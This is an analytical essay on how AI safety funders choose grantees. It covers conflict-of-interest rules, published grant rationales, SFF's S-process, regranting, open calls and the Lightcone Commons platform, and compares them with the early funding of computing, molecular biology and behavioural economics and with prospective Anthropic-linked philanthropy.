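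By 2025 Open Philanthropy had a formal policy requiring everyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might cause a conflict, and to update it at least once a year. The list covers family, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors, mentees, and anyone who supports them financially. The legal team reviews the lists, consults the organisation's leaders, and decides what the investigator must do about each serious conflict. Sometimes the investigator only has to tell the people who approve the grant. In other cases an independent reviewer must assess the grant, or the investigator must withdraw. Staff face no penalty for disclosing too much, but failing to disclose a conflict may count as a performance issue.

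This is stricter than Karnofsky's list, because investigators no longer decide how serious their own conflicts are. But the legal team also weighs whether a suitable alternative reviewer exists. With so few AI safety grantmakers, there may often be no other colleague who knows the subject, and disclosing the conflict to the approver may be the only practical step. The Swedish fellowships suggest that withdrawal may also achieve less than it seems to if the remaining judges know that the applicant is a colleague's friend. The policy also doesn't cover shared ideas, so an investigator who has never met an applicant but learned the subject on the same courses and forums has nothing to declare.

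Outsiders learn much less about personal ties between funders and grantees than the people who approve grants do. On the public page for its 2017 grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy disclosed household and family ties between people at the two organisations, so critics of the grant could take them into account. In August 2017 it stopped writing publicly about such relationships. The public summary of its current policy does not include figures on how often the legal team has required a second reviewer or a withdrawal, which would be the simplest evidence that the policy has any effect.

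The Long-Term Future Fund relied on its managers to judge one another's conflicts of interest. In 2019 a manager with a possible conflict described it in the fund's voting spreadsheet, and the others decided whether that manager should withdraw. Habryka, then one of the managers, said the group had so far always agreed with the person's own assessment. The managers may have been scrupulous, or they may have disliked overruling a colleague.

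### Publishing the reasons

A funder can also explain its grants in public and let strangers judge the explanations. The fullest attempt in AI safety was probably the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), a report on $875,150 in grants to 21 recipients. The fund took applications for a month, then for another two weeks after an unexpected gift of about $715,000. For most grants, the manager most in favour of the grant explained the decision.

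In their explanations, the managers were candid about relying on personal knowledge. One recommended a researcher partly because "multiple people we trust" had done so. Another, Alex Zhu, recommended grants of $30,000 each to three independent researchers, partly because he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to them. One of the three had co-founded a company with Zhu and served as its chief technology officer. Zhu said that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would assess the work of all three. MIRI received $50,000 in the same round.

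Habryka's explanations show that relying on personal trust could lead him to fund ideas he doubted, but could also favour insiders. He recommended a grant to Alex Turner, a doctoral student, because several researchers whose judgement he trusted were excited about Turner's research, although he doubted it would make much progress on the central problems. He also backed someone who had recently left an AI safety organisation, partly because moving a person who has already shown trustworthiness is easier than finding a new one. He thought an equally skilled outsider would need a few years to understand the community and prove trustworthy.

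Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed this, and one said that living near or otherwise knowing a grantmaker should not be a key part of getting a grant. Habryka replied that he had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 grantees he had written about. He said that good judgement shown in public discussions also counted, but that referrals from people he trusted mattered a good deal. The fund had received almost 100 applications, and he admitted turning down some plans that seemed good because he had no time to assess the applicants. He thought this was probably why the grants leaned towards people the managers had already dealt with.

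That admission is better evidence for the critics than most of what they have collected, and it exists only because the fund published its reasons. Publishing them didn't change who had won the money, though, and another participant in the discussion predicted that some of the harsher comments would make future grantmakers less willing to publish their reasons, or to do the job at all.

By the end of 2021 EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, had made public reports explicitly optional. Asking for privacy would very rarely hurt an individual's chances, though it might slightly hurt an established organisation's. The LTFF's chair, Asya Bergal, explained that several people had said they weren't applying because they didn't want a public report. Some worried about future employers, and someone asking for money for mental health support might not want that widely known. Bergal thought funding more people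 was worth the loss of transparency.

The fund had also become much busier, going from 211 applications and 34 grants in 2020 to 878 applications and 263 grants in the year to March 2023. Managers generally worked on it three to ten hours a week. If each explanation had taken three hours to write, a manager working five hours a week would have needed about three years to explain all 263 grants. When Bergal stepped down, she said the change gave up some of the fund's contribution to public knowledge in return for more good grants. She still thought the decision was right, but accepted that people could reasonably disagree.

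Grantees asked for privacy more often once it was available. *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reports that two of 34 grantees asked for no public report. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months in which 13 grantees, who received $529,819, asked for no public report, and another 25, who received $790,251, asked for anonymity. EA Funds' interim head had earlier assured a worried donor that EA Funds referred private grants to private funders, so that donors' money would not go to projects they couldn't see. But Zhang and colleagues count the 13 among the fund's own grantees, so either the practice had changed or it had many exceptions.

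Donors asked again after FTX's collapse showed many of them what can happen to money that outsiders cannot trace. Under a report by the Long-Term Future Fund (2023), one reader asked whether the fund should ever insist on publishing a grant if secrecy had no safety purpose. Another replied that people early in their careers might not want a small grant to tie them publicly to effective altruism (EA). That is a fair reason. But this privacy protects grantees from employers and strangers, and doesn't help a grantee who is afraid of the funder. It also hides the personal ties that readers had been able to question in 2019.

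One former manager said they chose not to return to the fund partly because they had grown sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with relatively little supervision. They suggested hiring managers with more time and less expertise, from a wider pool. The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has partly done this by employing full-time staff. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* also says the new fund will be "transparent by default". It will list grants in a public database, explain a representative sample of them, and include private grants in the totals of a quarterly report, the first planned for the end of 2026.

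### Several judges

The S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses, addresses the worry that one person's friendships or assumptions decide a grant. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant they evaluate, showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The curves usually slope downwards, because a group's second $100,000 tends to matter less than its first. A computer then simulates the recommenders taking turns to hand out money. At each turn, a recommender's next dollar goes to the applicant for whom it would do the most good according to that recommender's own curves, given what everyone has already handed out.

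Suppose two recommenders, Ann and Ben, each have $200,000 to give out in blocks of $100,000. They score each block out of ten for a research lab, a campaign group and a training course.

| Block of $100,000 | Ann's score | Ben's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, first | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Lab, second | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Campaign group, first | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Campaign group, second | 2 | 0 | 1 |
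| Course, first | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Course, second | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Ann goes first and funds the lab, which she scores at 9. Ben then chooses between the lab's second block, at 6, and the course's first, at 9, and funds the course. Ann funds the campaign group, her best remaining option at 7, and Ben gives the lab its second block. The lab gets $200,000 and the other two get $100,000 each, although Ben thinks the campaign group is worthless. A panel that funded the highest averages would have given the lab and the course $200,000 each and the campaign group nothing.

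In a real round, the steps are much smaller and the recommenders discuss their evaluations. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, they vote on which topics to discuss first and update the simulation with their new opinions until the end of the last meeting. Funders meanwhile draw similar curves to show how much they value deferring to each recommender. In at least one round, the funders could also adjust the final amounts.

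The procedure protects an unusual idea that one judge loves, but it would protect a judge's friend just as well. If Ann's friend ran the campaign group, Ben's low score still couldn't stop the grant, so SFF needs its rule that recommenders with a conflict must withdraw. The outcome also depends on which recommenders the funder chooses and how much money it gives each. If the funder had given Ben $300,000 and Ann only $100,000, Ann would have spent her money on the lab, and the campaign group would have received nothing.

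Partway through the LTFF's 2019 round, its managers worried that scoring every application together was rewarding grants that everybody vaguely liked and nobody was excited about. They switched to a system in which each manager could spend 15 per cent of the budget mostly at their own discretion, unless a colleague vetoed the grant, and could suggest how to spend a larger share. The new system added one grant and removed one. This suggests that changing the rule for combining opinions does little if the judges stay the same, though it was a single round and the managers had already discussed the applications.

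The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has tried harder than most funders to vary who judges applications. In 2025 it divided its twelve recommenders into a main track, a fairness track and a freedom track, but it reported that the recommenders crossed between tracks so much when evaluating applications that the divisions had become less meaningful. Its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, has long recruited people he respects whose views differ widely. According to Habryka, the results have included longevity research and advocacy for the legal rights of rivers. Most of the money goes to work on advanced AI. For 2026 SFF also searched publicly for recommenders, which lets people Tallinn has never heard of put themselves forward, although SFF still decides whom to appoint.

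Getting into a round has also become slightly easier. An applicant without a speculation grant can now take part if a recommender asks for it and evaluates the application, but an unknown applicant still needs an insider to take an interest.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also offers matching pledges, in which it promises to match outside donations to a group at an agreed rate, up to a limit. SFF says one purpose is to make grantees more independent, which would address their fear of offending a funder. But the pledge makes the group depend on both SFF and outside donors, and some of those donors would probably have given anyway.

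### Regranting

Giving budgets to several people should widen a funder's reach if each of them knows different people. The FTX Future Fund tried this in 2022 but closed later that year, too soon for anyone to learn much from the grants' results. Manifund's smaller programme has lasted longer, and it publishes every grant.

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants, worth about $2 million, between April 2025 and June 2026. The eight best-funded projects received $1.1 million of that, and seven of them had money from more than one regrantor. The largest sum, $365,000, went to Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI. Five regrantors contributed, including the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who gave $200,000 and said he had asked the group to apply. These may all be excellent choices, but the field had hardly overlooked Forethought.

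The small grants reach a wider range of people and projects. Ryan Kidd of MATS made 38 of the 146 grants, none for more than $20,000. He paid for a researcher to travel from China to a conference, a student to present work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and travel to New Zealand's first AI safety conference. Other regrantors gave $5,000 to a project on eligibility for organ donation and $400 to a campaign against killing male chicks. Few institutional funders would spend time on grants this small.

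Regrantors often relied on references when making larger grants to newer groups. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young safety group in Sydney, and wrote that his view of it was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Thomas Larsen asked several people he trusted about a team before giving it $40,000 for a project on how AI systems might cooperate without communicating. Both did roughly what a Coefficient Giving grantmaker would have done, but with a smaller budget and fewer approvals. The programme would be easier to judge if regrantors recorded whether they had known each grantee beforehand. Some already mention ties voluntarily. When Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone, for example, she noted that her employer had been working with it.

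The Lightcone grants also show how regranting can help a critic. Four regrantors gave the organisation $135,000, and two of them said it had trouble getting money from the usual funders. Lightcone's head, Habryka, had spent years quarrelling in public with the largest of these, Coefficient Giving. The sum was small compared with what a large funder can withdraw, but it did not need Coefficient Giving's approval.

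### Open calls

Funders can most directly answer the complaint that strangers can't get in by publishing an open call. But an open call, such as Coefficient Giving's 2025 request for technical safety proposals, need not work like an anonymous competition. Jake Mendel, who works on the organisation's technical team, wrote in a passage quoted by Hazell that he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals. He writes calls describing the research the team wants, suggests safety projects to promising researchers, and steers applicants towards more ambitious or better-targeted ideas.

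This helps applicants, especially those who don't know what a good proposal looks like. But it most helps people who are already talking to the staff, since they learn what the team wants before they write. A stranger who answers the same published call may compete against a proposal that a staff member helped to shape.

Open calls also need people to read the applications. Coefficient Giving paused its AI governance call partly to free staff for active grantmaking, which depends on whom those staff can find. It may have had good reasons, but the pause removed a measure that helps strangers, and it suggests that funders treat open calls as something to offer when they have staff to spare.

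The LTFF stayed open to all applicants but became slow to answer them. Bergal had replaced three application rounds a year with a form that anyone could fill in at any time, and thought this brought in good grants that other funders would have missed. Between January 2022 and April 2023 the median applicant waited 29 days for an answer, but across the fund's history the average was 54, because a few people waited a very long time. Bergal apologised and advised applicants with urgent deadlines to try other funders too. The Transformative AI Fund hopes that full-time staff will respond faster, but has declined to promise response times until it can meet them.

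The UK AISI has gone furthest in separating access to funding from personal connections, because outside experts reviewed the shortlisted proposals for its Alignment Project. The applicants came from far more institutions than any grantmaker could know personally. This doesn't show that the winners were better than those a funder relying on personal networks would have chosen. Finding out would require following both groups for several years.

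### A platform for donors who know nobody

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to ease the trust bottleneck he thinks new donors face. *Lightcone Commons* offers donors all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money, and lets them read or watch the evaluators arguing with one another. Habryka thinks a donor who brings a trusted evaluator needs only two or three hours, one who knows none of the evaluators should spend about ten, and one who wants to pick projects personally should spend about 50.

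The platform uses a version of the S-process. Evaluators rank projects in the order in which they would fund them, and donors can rank projects, evaluators or both. When two donors want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Suppose one donor is giving $4 million and wants a project to have $100,000, while another is giving $1 million and wants it to have $150,000. The larger donor pays $80,000 of the first $100,000 and the smaller pays $20,000. The smaller donor then pays the other $50,000 alone. This reduces the temptation to hold back in the hope that someone else will pay. Donors can leave until a round is final, but anyone who then fails to pay within two months may never take part again.

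After ten hours of reading, a donor can judge whether an evaluator argues clearly and answers objections, but not whether the evaluator's past grants did any good, which is harder to discover and matters more. The payment scheme could make this worse. Evaluators earn 2 per cent of the money they direct, so one who attracts $5 million earns up to $100,000 from the round. This is a good way to persuade busy people to do the work, but it also gives them a reason to favour projects that donors will like.

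Applicants should find it easier to be considered than at SFF. They don't need a speculation grant, the form has four required sections, and evaluators can recommend groups that never applied. The platform has also imported applications from the LTFF and Manifund. But evaluators don't have to read every application, and Lightcone's staff rate each one from one to five stars before the evaluators see it. A reader asked whether those ratings would tilt funding toward the staff's tastes. They easily could, because an evaluator short of time will probably start with the five-star applications.

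The most valuable feature for a funder's critics is that nobody can veto a grant. If an applicant has offended Dustin Moskovitz, an evaluator backed by another donor can still recommend them in the same round, whereas a single LTFF manager used to be able to block a grant. The benefit to critics will be less clear in later rounds, because evaluators will be able to read what earlier evaluators wrote about an applicant, if those evaluators made their comments widely visible. One bad impression may therefore follow a researcher for years. Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator in the first round, wrote that the only restriction on who can take part is that they must be trusted to keep the necessary confidences. Confidentiality will be harder to ensure as more donors join.

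Applications for the platform's first round closed on 23 August 2026, and by mid-November Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* had announced that the grants had been decided. Habryka had planned to hold a round every three months after that, and hoped to move to monthly rounds in 2027.

His tentative list of first-round donors doesn't yet suggest that many people without connections are using the platform. Of the roughly $24 million listed, about $19 million came from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, all of which were already funding the field. Two anonymous donors, who may or may not be new, gave about $5 million. So at first the platform mostly brought existing money together, with the benefit that donors could see one another's reasoning.

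One of those contributions, from the LTFF, created a conflict of interest because Habryka and Caleb Parikh, the LTFF's last head, both managed the fund and served as evaluators on the platform distributing its money. Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's money to avoid any appearance of a conflict. A reader of *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* welcomed the waiver but said fees were the smaller issue, because in so small a field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people recommending them. The reader thought this inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

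### Who chooses the judges

Disclosing conflicts of interest and withdrawing from the decisions they affect do the most to limit favours to friends, provided someone other than the grantmaker enforces both. Open calls do the most for applicants the grantmakers don't know. Critics gain most from having several donors who decide separately, so regranting and a platform without vetoes help them more than any promise of fair treatment. None of these measures does much for an applicant who gets a lukewarm reference from a colleague they have annoyed.

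Nearly all of them also leave the choice of judges to a small group. An evaluator can join Lightcone Commons only if a donor brings them in or Habryka picks them. He confirmed seven evaluators for the first round, including himself. He, Mowshowitz and Parikh had already judged grants for SFF or the LTFF. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come from MIRI, which the LTFF had funded, and Yafah Edelman comes from Epoch AI, which Coefficient Giving funds. Parikh also runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, another of the platform's donors, and advises the Transformative AI Fund. Bergal chaired the LTFF while working at Open Philanthropy, and Larsen helped write the LTFF's 2024 report before he gave out Manifund's money.

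These people don't all think alike. Habryka and Open Philanthropy have disagreed bitterly, and Mowshowitz was a sceptic on the 2021 SFF panel. An applicant whom one of them dislikes may well find another who is enthusiastic, which is a substantial benefit. But they know one another and many write on the same forums, so all of them could reject a proposal that makes sense only to people outside those discussions.

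A funder could instead choose judges based on their public reviews. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a platform where anyone with opinions about AI safety projects can review them and build a visible record. It starts with a $1 million round run with Manifund. Readers will be able to judge a reviewer's reasoning from the record, but it will take years to learn whether the reviewer was right. In the meantime, donors will have to decide whose reviews to trust.

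Independent organisations can also check grantmakers' judgement. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, evaluates funds on behalf of ordinary donors and used to rely on its evaluation of the LTFF. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) explains that this evaluation doesn't carry over to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a different scope. Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can wanted to complete several new evaluations of funders working on global catastrophic risks in 2026 and approached eight candidates, but it completed fewer than it had hoped.

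## When other young fields outgrew their networks, and whether AI safety has

AI safety funders have changed their procedures, but most still find many of their grantees through people they know. Computing, molecular biology and behavioural economics also started with a few funders who backed researchers largely on personal judgement, but these fields later stopped relying on personal networks. Their histories show whom networked funding left out and what ended it. They can't show that it usually works, because they are a biased sample. Few people write histories of fields that a small circle funded and that failed.

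### Computing and the Pentagon's small office

In the late 1950s the US Army could still publish a list of every electronic stored-program computer in the country. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) to prevent further technological surprises. In 1962 ARPA opened an office for computing research under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people and computers to work as partners. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, describes how the office worked.

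Programme managers in Licklider's office, usually academics serving for two years, chose projects without peer review and needed to convince only the head of the office and the head of ARPA. Directors could pick their own successors. Licklider chose Ivan Sutherland, whom he had come across when Sutherland was a graduate student at MIT and its Lincoln Laboratory. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the office at the end of the 1960s, came from the same two places. The office's budget grew from $9 million in 1962 to $23 million in 1970. The 1970 budget is close to $200 million in today's money, or about a fifth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

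Most of the money went to a few universities, chiefly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. MIT's Project MAC, which developed ways for many people to use one computer at once, received $25 million between 1963 and 1970. Robert Taylor, the office's third director, could not remember funding one person's work. He reasoned that an individual researcher could find money in many other places, while large teams could not. The office's best-known project was the ARPANET, a computer network that grew into the internet.

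Researchers at other universities lost out, and eventually many of ARPA's own students did too. The office trained a generation of them but did little to help those who wanted to continue the research elsewhere. The National Research Council sees a benefit in this, because graduates who couldn't make a career inside the circle carried its ideas into industry more quickly.

ARPA's narrowness did less harm than it might have because the government had other ways to fund computing. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, gave smaller grants to individuals at a wide range of universities, mostly after peer review. The navy's research office made small grants to new people, and ARPA then funded the most promising of them. The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) gives the example of Michael Stonebraker, a Berkeley computer scientist who wanted to build a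 relational database, which stores information in linked tables. ARPA and the navy's research office both turned him down because the Pentagon was already paying for other database research. The NSF, an air force research office and another part of the navy paid for it instead, and the relational approach became one of the main ways of designing databases.

The National Research Council concludes that no single approach to funding can sustain a field. Stonebraker's case illustrates this well, but it is one success among projects the council chose to study. Nobody knows how many good proposals were rejected by ARPA and never found a second funder.

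The early arrangement ended for political reasons. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress barred the military from paying for research without a direct or apparent link to a military function. The law was short-lived, but ARPA moved towards practical applications and more formal management. When Licklider came back to run the office in 1974, he found it had changed, and after he left the agency had trouble replacing him. The NSF raised its computing office's spending on basic research from $4.1 million in 1971 to $9 million in 1973, which only partly replaced what the Pentagon had cut. By 1977 the NSF was the largest federal funder of basic research in computer science.

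The field had also grown too large for one circle. The United States had six university departments of computer science and engineering in 1965 and 56 ten years later. The National Research Council calls Licklider and his colleagues victims of their own success, since they no longer had to persuade anybody that computing was a serious subject. But the office changed its methods because Congress forced it to, not in response to the field's growth, and the NSF happened to be ready to take over much of the work.

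A later ARPA project became open to strangers without becoming slow. Around 1980 the agency began funding MOSIS, a service that manufactured experimental computer chips from designs researchers sent over the network. It combined many people's designs in one production run and returned the chips in four to ten weeks. At first only ARPA's own chip researchers and other defence contractors could use it. The NSF took over its administration in 1982 and let in the researchers it sponsored, and by 1989 people at more than 360 institutions had used it. The number of projects rose from 258 in 1981 to 1,880 in 1989. MOSIS could accept designs from strangers because they could easily be checked against published manufacturing rules. Few things AI safety researchers need are as easy to check, but access to computing power and AI models may come close.

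### Molecular biology and Warren Weaver

Warren Weaver, a mathematician with no training in biology, took charge of the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme in 1932. He believed that the methods of physics and chemistry would transform the study of living things, and in 1938 he called the new subject "molecular biology". He and a handful of officers chose grantees by visiting laboratories, asking leading scientists about one another and writing up their impressions in diaries. According to the historian Lily Kay, the foundation spent about $25 million on the programme in the United States between 1932 and 1959.

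The Rockefeller Foundation supported Linus Pauling's work on the structure of proteins at Caltech, and X-ray studies of large biological molecules in Britain. Most of the scientists who won Nobel prizes in the 1950s and early 1960s for work on the molecular basis of heredity had received Rockefeller money at some point. But Weaver often backed people whom other scientists already admired, so their success is weaker evidence of his foresight than it looks.

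Weaver's tastes also decided what the foundation would not support. In the 1930s the biochemist Joseph Needham and several colleagues asked it to fund a Cambridge institute to study the chemistry of how embryos take shape. It declined, though the question later became central to biology. Kay argued that the foundation's preferences steered the whole subject towards expensive physical instruments and away from other ways of studying life. Other historians doubt that it had so much influence.

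Government money made Weaver's circle much less important. The budget of the National Institutes of Health grew from about $8 million in 1947 to more than $1 billion in 1966, and panels of scientists recommended which outside researchers should get grants. The Rockefeller Foundation moved a growing share of its science money into agriculture. The new money came with its own system of review, so biology's funding method changed without Weaver having to change his. Nobody has arranged such a system for most of the private money that AI safety expects.

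### Behavioural economics and its chosen ten

Behavioural economics studies how people's real choices differ from those of the perfectly calculating person in economic theory. In the early 1980s few economists took it seriously. Eric Wanner, a psychologist by training, started a programme for it at the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and continued it when he became president of the Russell Sage Foundation in 1986. One early grant let the economist Richard Thaler spend a year in Vancouver working with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

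In 1992 the Russell Sage Foundation brought together ten researchers as the Behavioral Economics Roundtable. They included Thaler, Kahneman, Kahneman's long-time collaborator Amos Tversky, and the economists George Akerlof, Thomas Schelling and Robert Shiller. The Roundtable made small grants to young researchers and, from 1994, ran a summer school for doctoral students. It cost far less than Licklider's or Weaver's programmes. Five of its ten original members later won the Nobel prize in economics.

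The Roundtable's members were choosing students who would extend their own work, much as AI safety researchers do when they act as recommenders. None of them represented the older school of Herbert Simon, who had argued since the 1950s that people settle for choices that are good enough. The Roundtable also didn't include Vernon Smith, whose laboratory markets often behaved much as standard theory predicted. But Smith didn't need its approval, because he had government grants and experimental economists had their own society. In 2002 he shared the Nobel prize with Kahneman.

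The Roundtable became less important once its students found jobs in leading economics departments. Young behavioural economists could then publish in ordinary economics journals and apply for the same posts and grants as other economists. The field needed only a small, cheap network because an older discipline already had ways to judge strangers. In the earlier cost model, this would make the turning point come sooner. The transition took about 15 years.

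In each of the three fields, Congress, a much larger funder or an established discipline overtook the original funders. None of those funders decided that they had too many applicants to keep choosing people in the old way. The people the circle left out could usually ask for money elsewhere, at the time or soon afterwards.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Replacing a small circle with panels does not by itself open a field to outsiders, as a study of American biomedical research illustrates. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. It used an algorithm that groups papers by their titles, abstracts and keywords to identify the narrow subfields in which each scientist had recently published, then compared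 these with similar subfields whose leading scientist had lived.

After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison. Everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. That increase grew, and after five years it had fully offset the co-authors' decline.

The new papers were unusually good, judging by citations. Non-collaborators published about 38 per cent more papers that ranked in the most-cited 1 per cent of their year, while the number of little-cited papers hardly changed. The contributors were mostly newcomers to the subfield rather than the star's old rivals, though they weren't necessarily young. They worked on the subfield's main questions, but drew more on recent research and on work from outside the subfield. They did not generally overturn what the star had believed.

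Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a famous figure was enough to keep these outsiders away. Grantmaking power does not explain it, because only three of the 452 stars had sat on the panels that judge federal grant applications in the five years before their deaths. Another three had edited journals. Entry rose by about 13 per cent after the death of a star with an above-average citation record, and by a statistically insignificant 4 per cent after the death of a less-cited one.

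They also found hints that the star's friends could keep a subfield closed. Fewer newcomers arrived if the star's collaborators sat on funding panels, or if researchers in the subfield mostly wrote papers with one another. But the difference between close-knit and looser subfields could have been due to chance, and they present all these comparisons as correlations.

The study supports the critics' claim that an established group can keep out good ideas without anyone intending it. It also weakens the case for one of their remedies, having strangers judge grants. Biomedical researchers in the United States depend heavily on a public agency that uses peer review, and outsiders still hesitated. Even if strangers judged every AI safety grant, a new researcher might avoid a topic because a well-known person dominates it.

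Biomedical research has hundreds of thousands of people and many small specialisms, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organised differently. Matters are probably worse in AI safety in one respect, because very few of the stars they studied had any direct say over grants, whereas several of the best-known people in AI safety help decide who gets money. Two of the seven evaluators in Lightcone Commons' first round, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lead the institute where the field's central arguments took shape. Newcomers who disagree with them have a financial reason to hesitate as well as a psychological one.

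### How big AI safety has become

Nobody keeps an official count of the people who work on AI safety. The best-known estimates come from Stephen McAleese, who added up the staff of organisations in the field. He counted about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, of whom roughly 600 did technical work. By his estimates, the field nearly tripled in three years, and it is probably larger now.

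The method tends to miss people who work on related problems in universities or companies without calling it AI safety, so it partly measures the field as people in the network define it. Roytburg and Miller's search of conference papers found 4,564 people who had written at least two papers on AI safety or ethics. Many would not count as AI safety workers under a narrow definition, but some are presumably doing research that a safety funder would want.

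More people are trying to enter the field than already work in it. Transformer reported that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. If MATS runs three cohorts of 100 people a year and accepts one applicant in twenty, it receives about 6,000 applications a year. Even if some people apply more than once, that is several times McAleese's estimate of the whole field. MATS also adds workers quickly, about 240 a year if it has 300 graduates and 80 per cent of them stay in the field.

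There are far fewer grantmakers. Hazell estimated 30 to 60 after about 20 minutes' work in March 2026, or 70 to 90 if programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs are included. By the same estimate, these people directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 and will direct more than $1 billion in 2026, or about $22 million each if there are 45 of them.

That is a lot of money per person, but grantmakers don't have many people to know. With 1,100 workers in the field, 45 grantmakers have about 24 workers each. Suppose each grantmaker knows 150 people well, and each of those people is known by five grantmakers on average. Together the grantmakers would know 1,350 people, enough to cover everyone McAleese counted. But they would know very few of the thousands applying to MATS. So the network may be large enough to judge people who already work in AI safety, but far too small to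 judge those who want to.

### Money promised and money paid

Much more money may be coming, and most of it depends on Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three large sources of charitable money linked to the company, which were worth roughly the following amounts at the offering price.

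| Source | Value at $83 a share | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Shares held by Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable announced |
| Shares pledged by employees, plus the company's matching gifts | $66 billion | For many employees, mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their shares | $112 billion | Up to a year after the listing for most of their shares |

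The founders' promise is the largest of the three and the least certain. Anthropic's filing describes their pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not settled how much they will give, when, or to whom. Employees' gifts could also take a long time to reach working charities. Many employees will use donor-advised funds, which let a donor give the money away later, and the law does not require these funds to pay out anything each year.

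All these values change with the share price. The shares fell from around $95 on Thursday 19 November to $87.64 at the following Monday's close, and the company's fund and the employees' gifts together lost about $12 billion on paper. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014 (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

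The amounts already paid are tiny by comparison. Canelakes lists a first $500,000 from a $50 million commitment, which went to a food bank, a winter shelter and other charities around San Francisco. Anthropic has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but says it won't use the Public Benefit Fund's shares for political spending like this.

It is also unclear how much will go to AI safety. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic intends to continue much of its own safety research inside the company and wants the fund to support other kinds of giving. The effects of AI on jobs are one likely subject. Employees' gifts matter more for AI safety because many staff have close ties to effective altruism. If 5 per cent of the $66 billion went to the field over five years, that would be $660 million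 a year, about two-thirds of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. At 1 per cent, it would be $132 million a year.

In September Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projected that AI wealth would add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole. Stan notes that the figure was modelled on the assumption that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares. Pollard reports that Berger doesn't expect his organisation to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in what follows.

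Stan also points out that if AI companies' shareholders fund the outside organisations that scrutinise those companies, that funding will rise and fall with the companies' share prices. The new donors would also have a personal stake in how the public sees their employer. They may still be willing to fund its critics, and some probably joined the company because they worry about AI. But a field that now depends on one main donor could come to depend on several thousand current and former employees of the same company.

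### Three signs of a field that has outgrown its network

The histories and the earlier cost model suggest three signs that a field has outgrown its network: most good applicants are strangers to the funder, good proposals are waiting unread, and other funders can pay people who disagree with the largest one. The first two are signs that the field is now losing a lot by relying on personal vetting. The third is a sign that the field can do without it, or at least tolerate a funder that relies on it.

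Funders of technical AI safety research probably do support more strangers than acquaintances, judging by the range of institutions that applied to the British government's Alignment Project and the number of grants from Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical proposals. No funder has published the share of its successful applicants whom none of its staff or referees had met before, a figure that would settle the question.

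The evidence is weaker for policy work and for founding new organisations, because the poor response to Coefficient Giving's AI governance call has more than one possible explanation. A former official's record may also be easier to check through references than through a written proposal, because much of what officials achieve never becomes public.

Good proposals are waiting. Hazell found it especially hard to refuse people because of a staff shortage rather than the quality of their idea, and writes that a week's shallow look at an area the team had noticed but never properly investigated could turn up exciting opportunities. A funder that knew its field thoroughly would not often find such opportunities in a week. Hazell was trying to recruit grantmakers and had reason to stress the shortage, but Coefficient Giving's decision to close a call partly for lack of staff is independent evidence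 of it.

Hazell proposes hiring more grantmakers, which would expand the present method and work for a while. But if AI safety funding reached $3 billion a year, keeping each grantmaker's share at $22 million would take about 136 of them, three times as many as now. Most of the obvious candidates already work in the field, so hiring them would take people away from research or policy. Panels can instead draw on hundreds of university researchers for a few days a year each, and Transformer's reporting suggests that many more academics now take AI safety seriously. ARPA's compromise was to bring in academics for two years and then send them back.

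AI safety has become better at funding people who disagree, but it still falls well short of computing in the 1970s. Lightcone lost much of its support from Coefficient Giving and found some from Manifund's regrantors and others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has backed campaign groups that Coefficient Giving would not. But the Center for AI Policy applied to three funders and all three refused. They may have been right, but they belong to a group of funders who often consult one another and hire from the same places.

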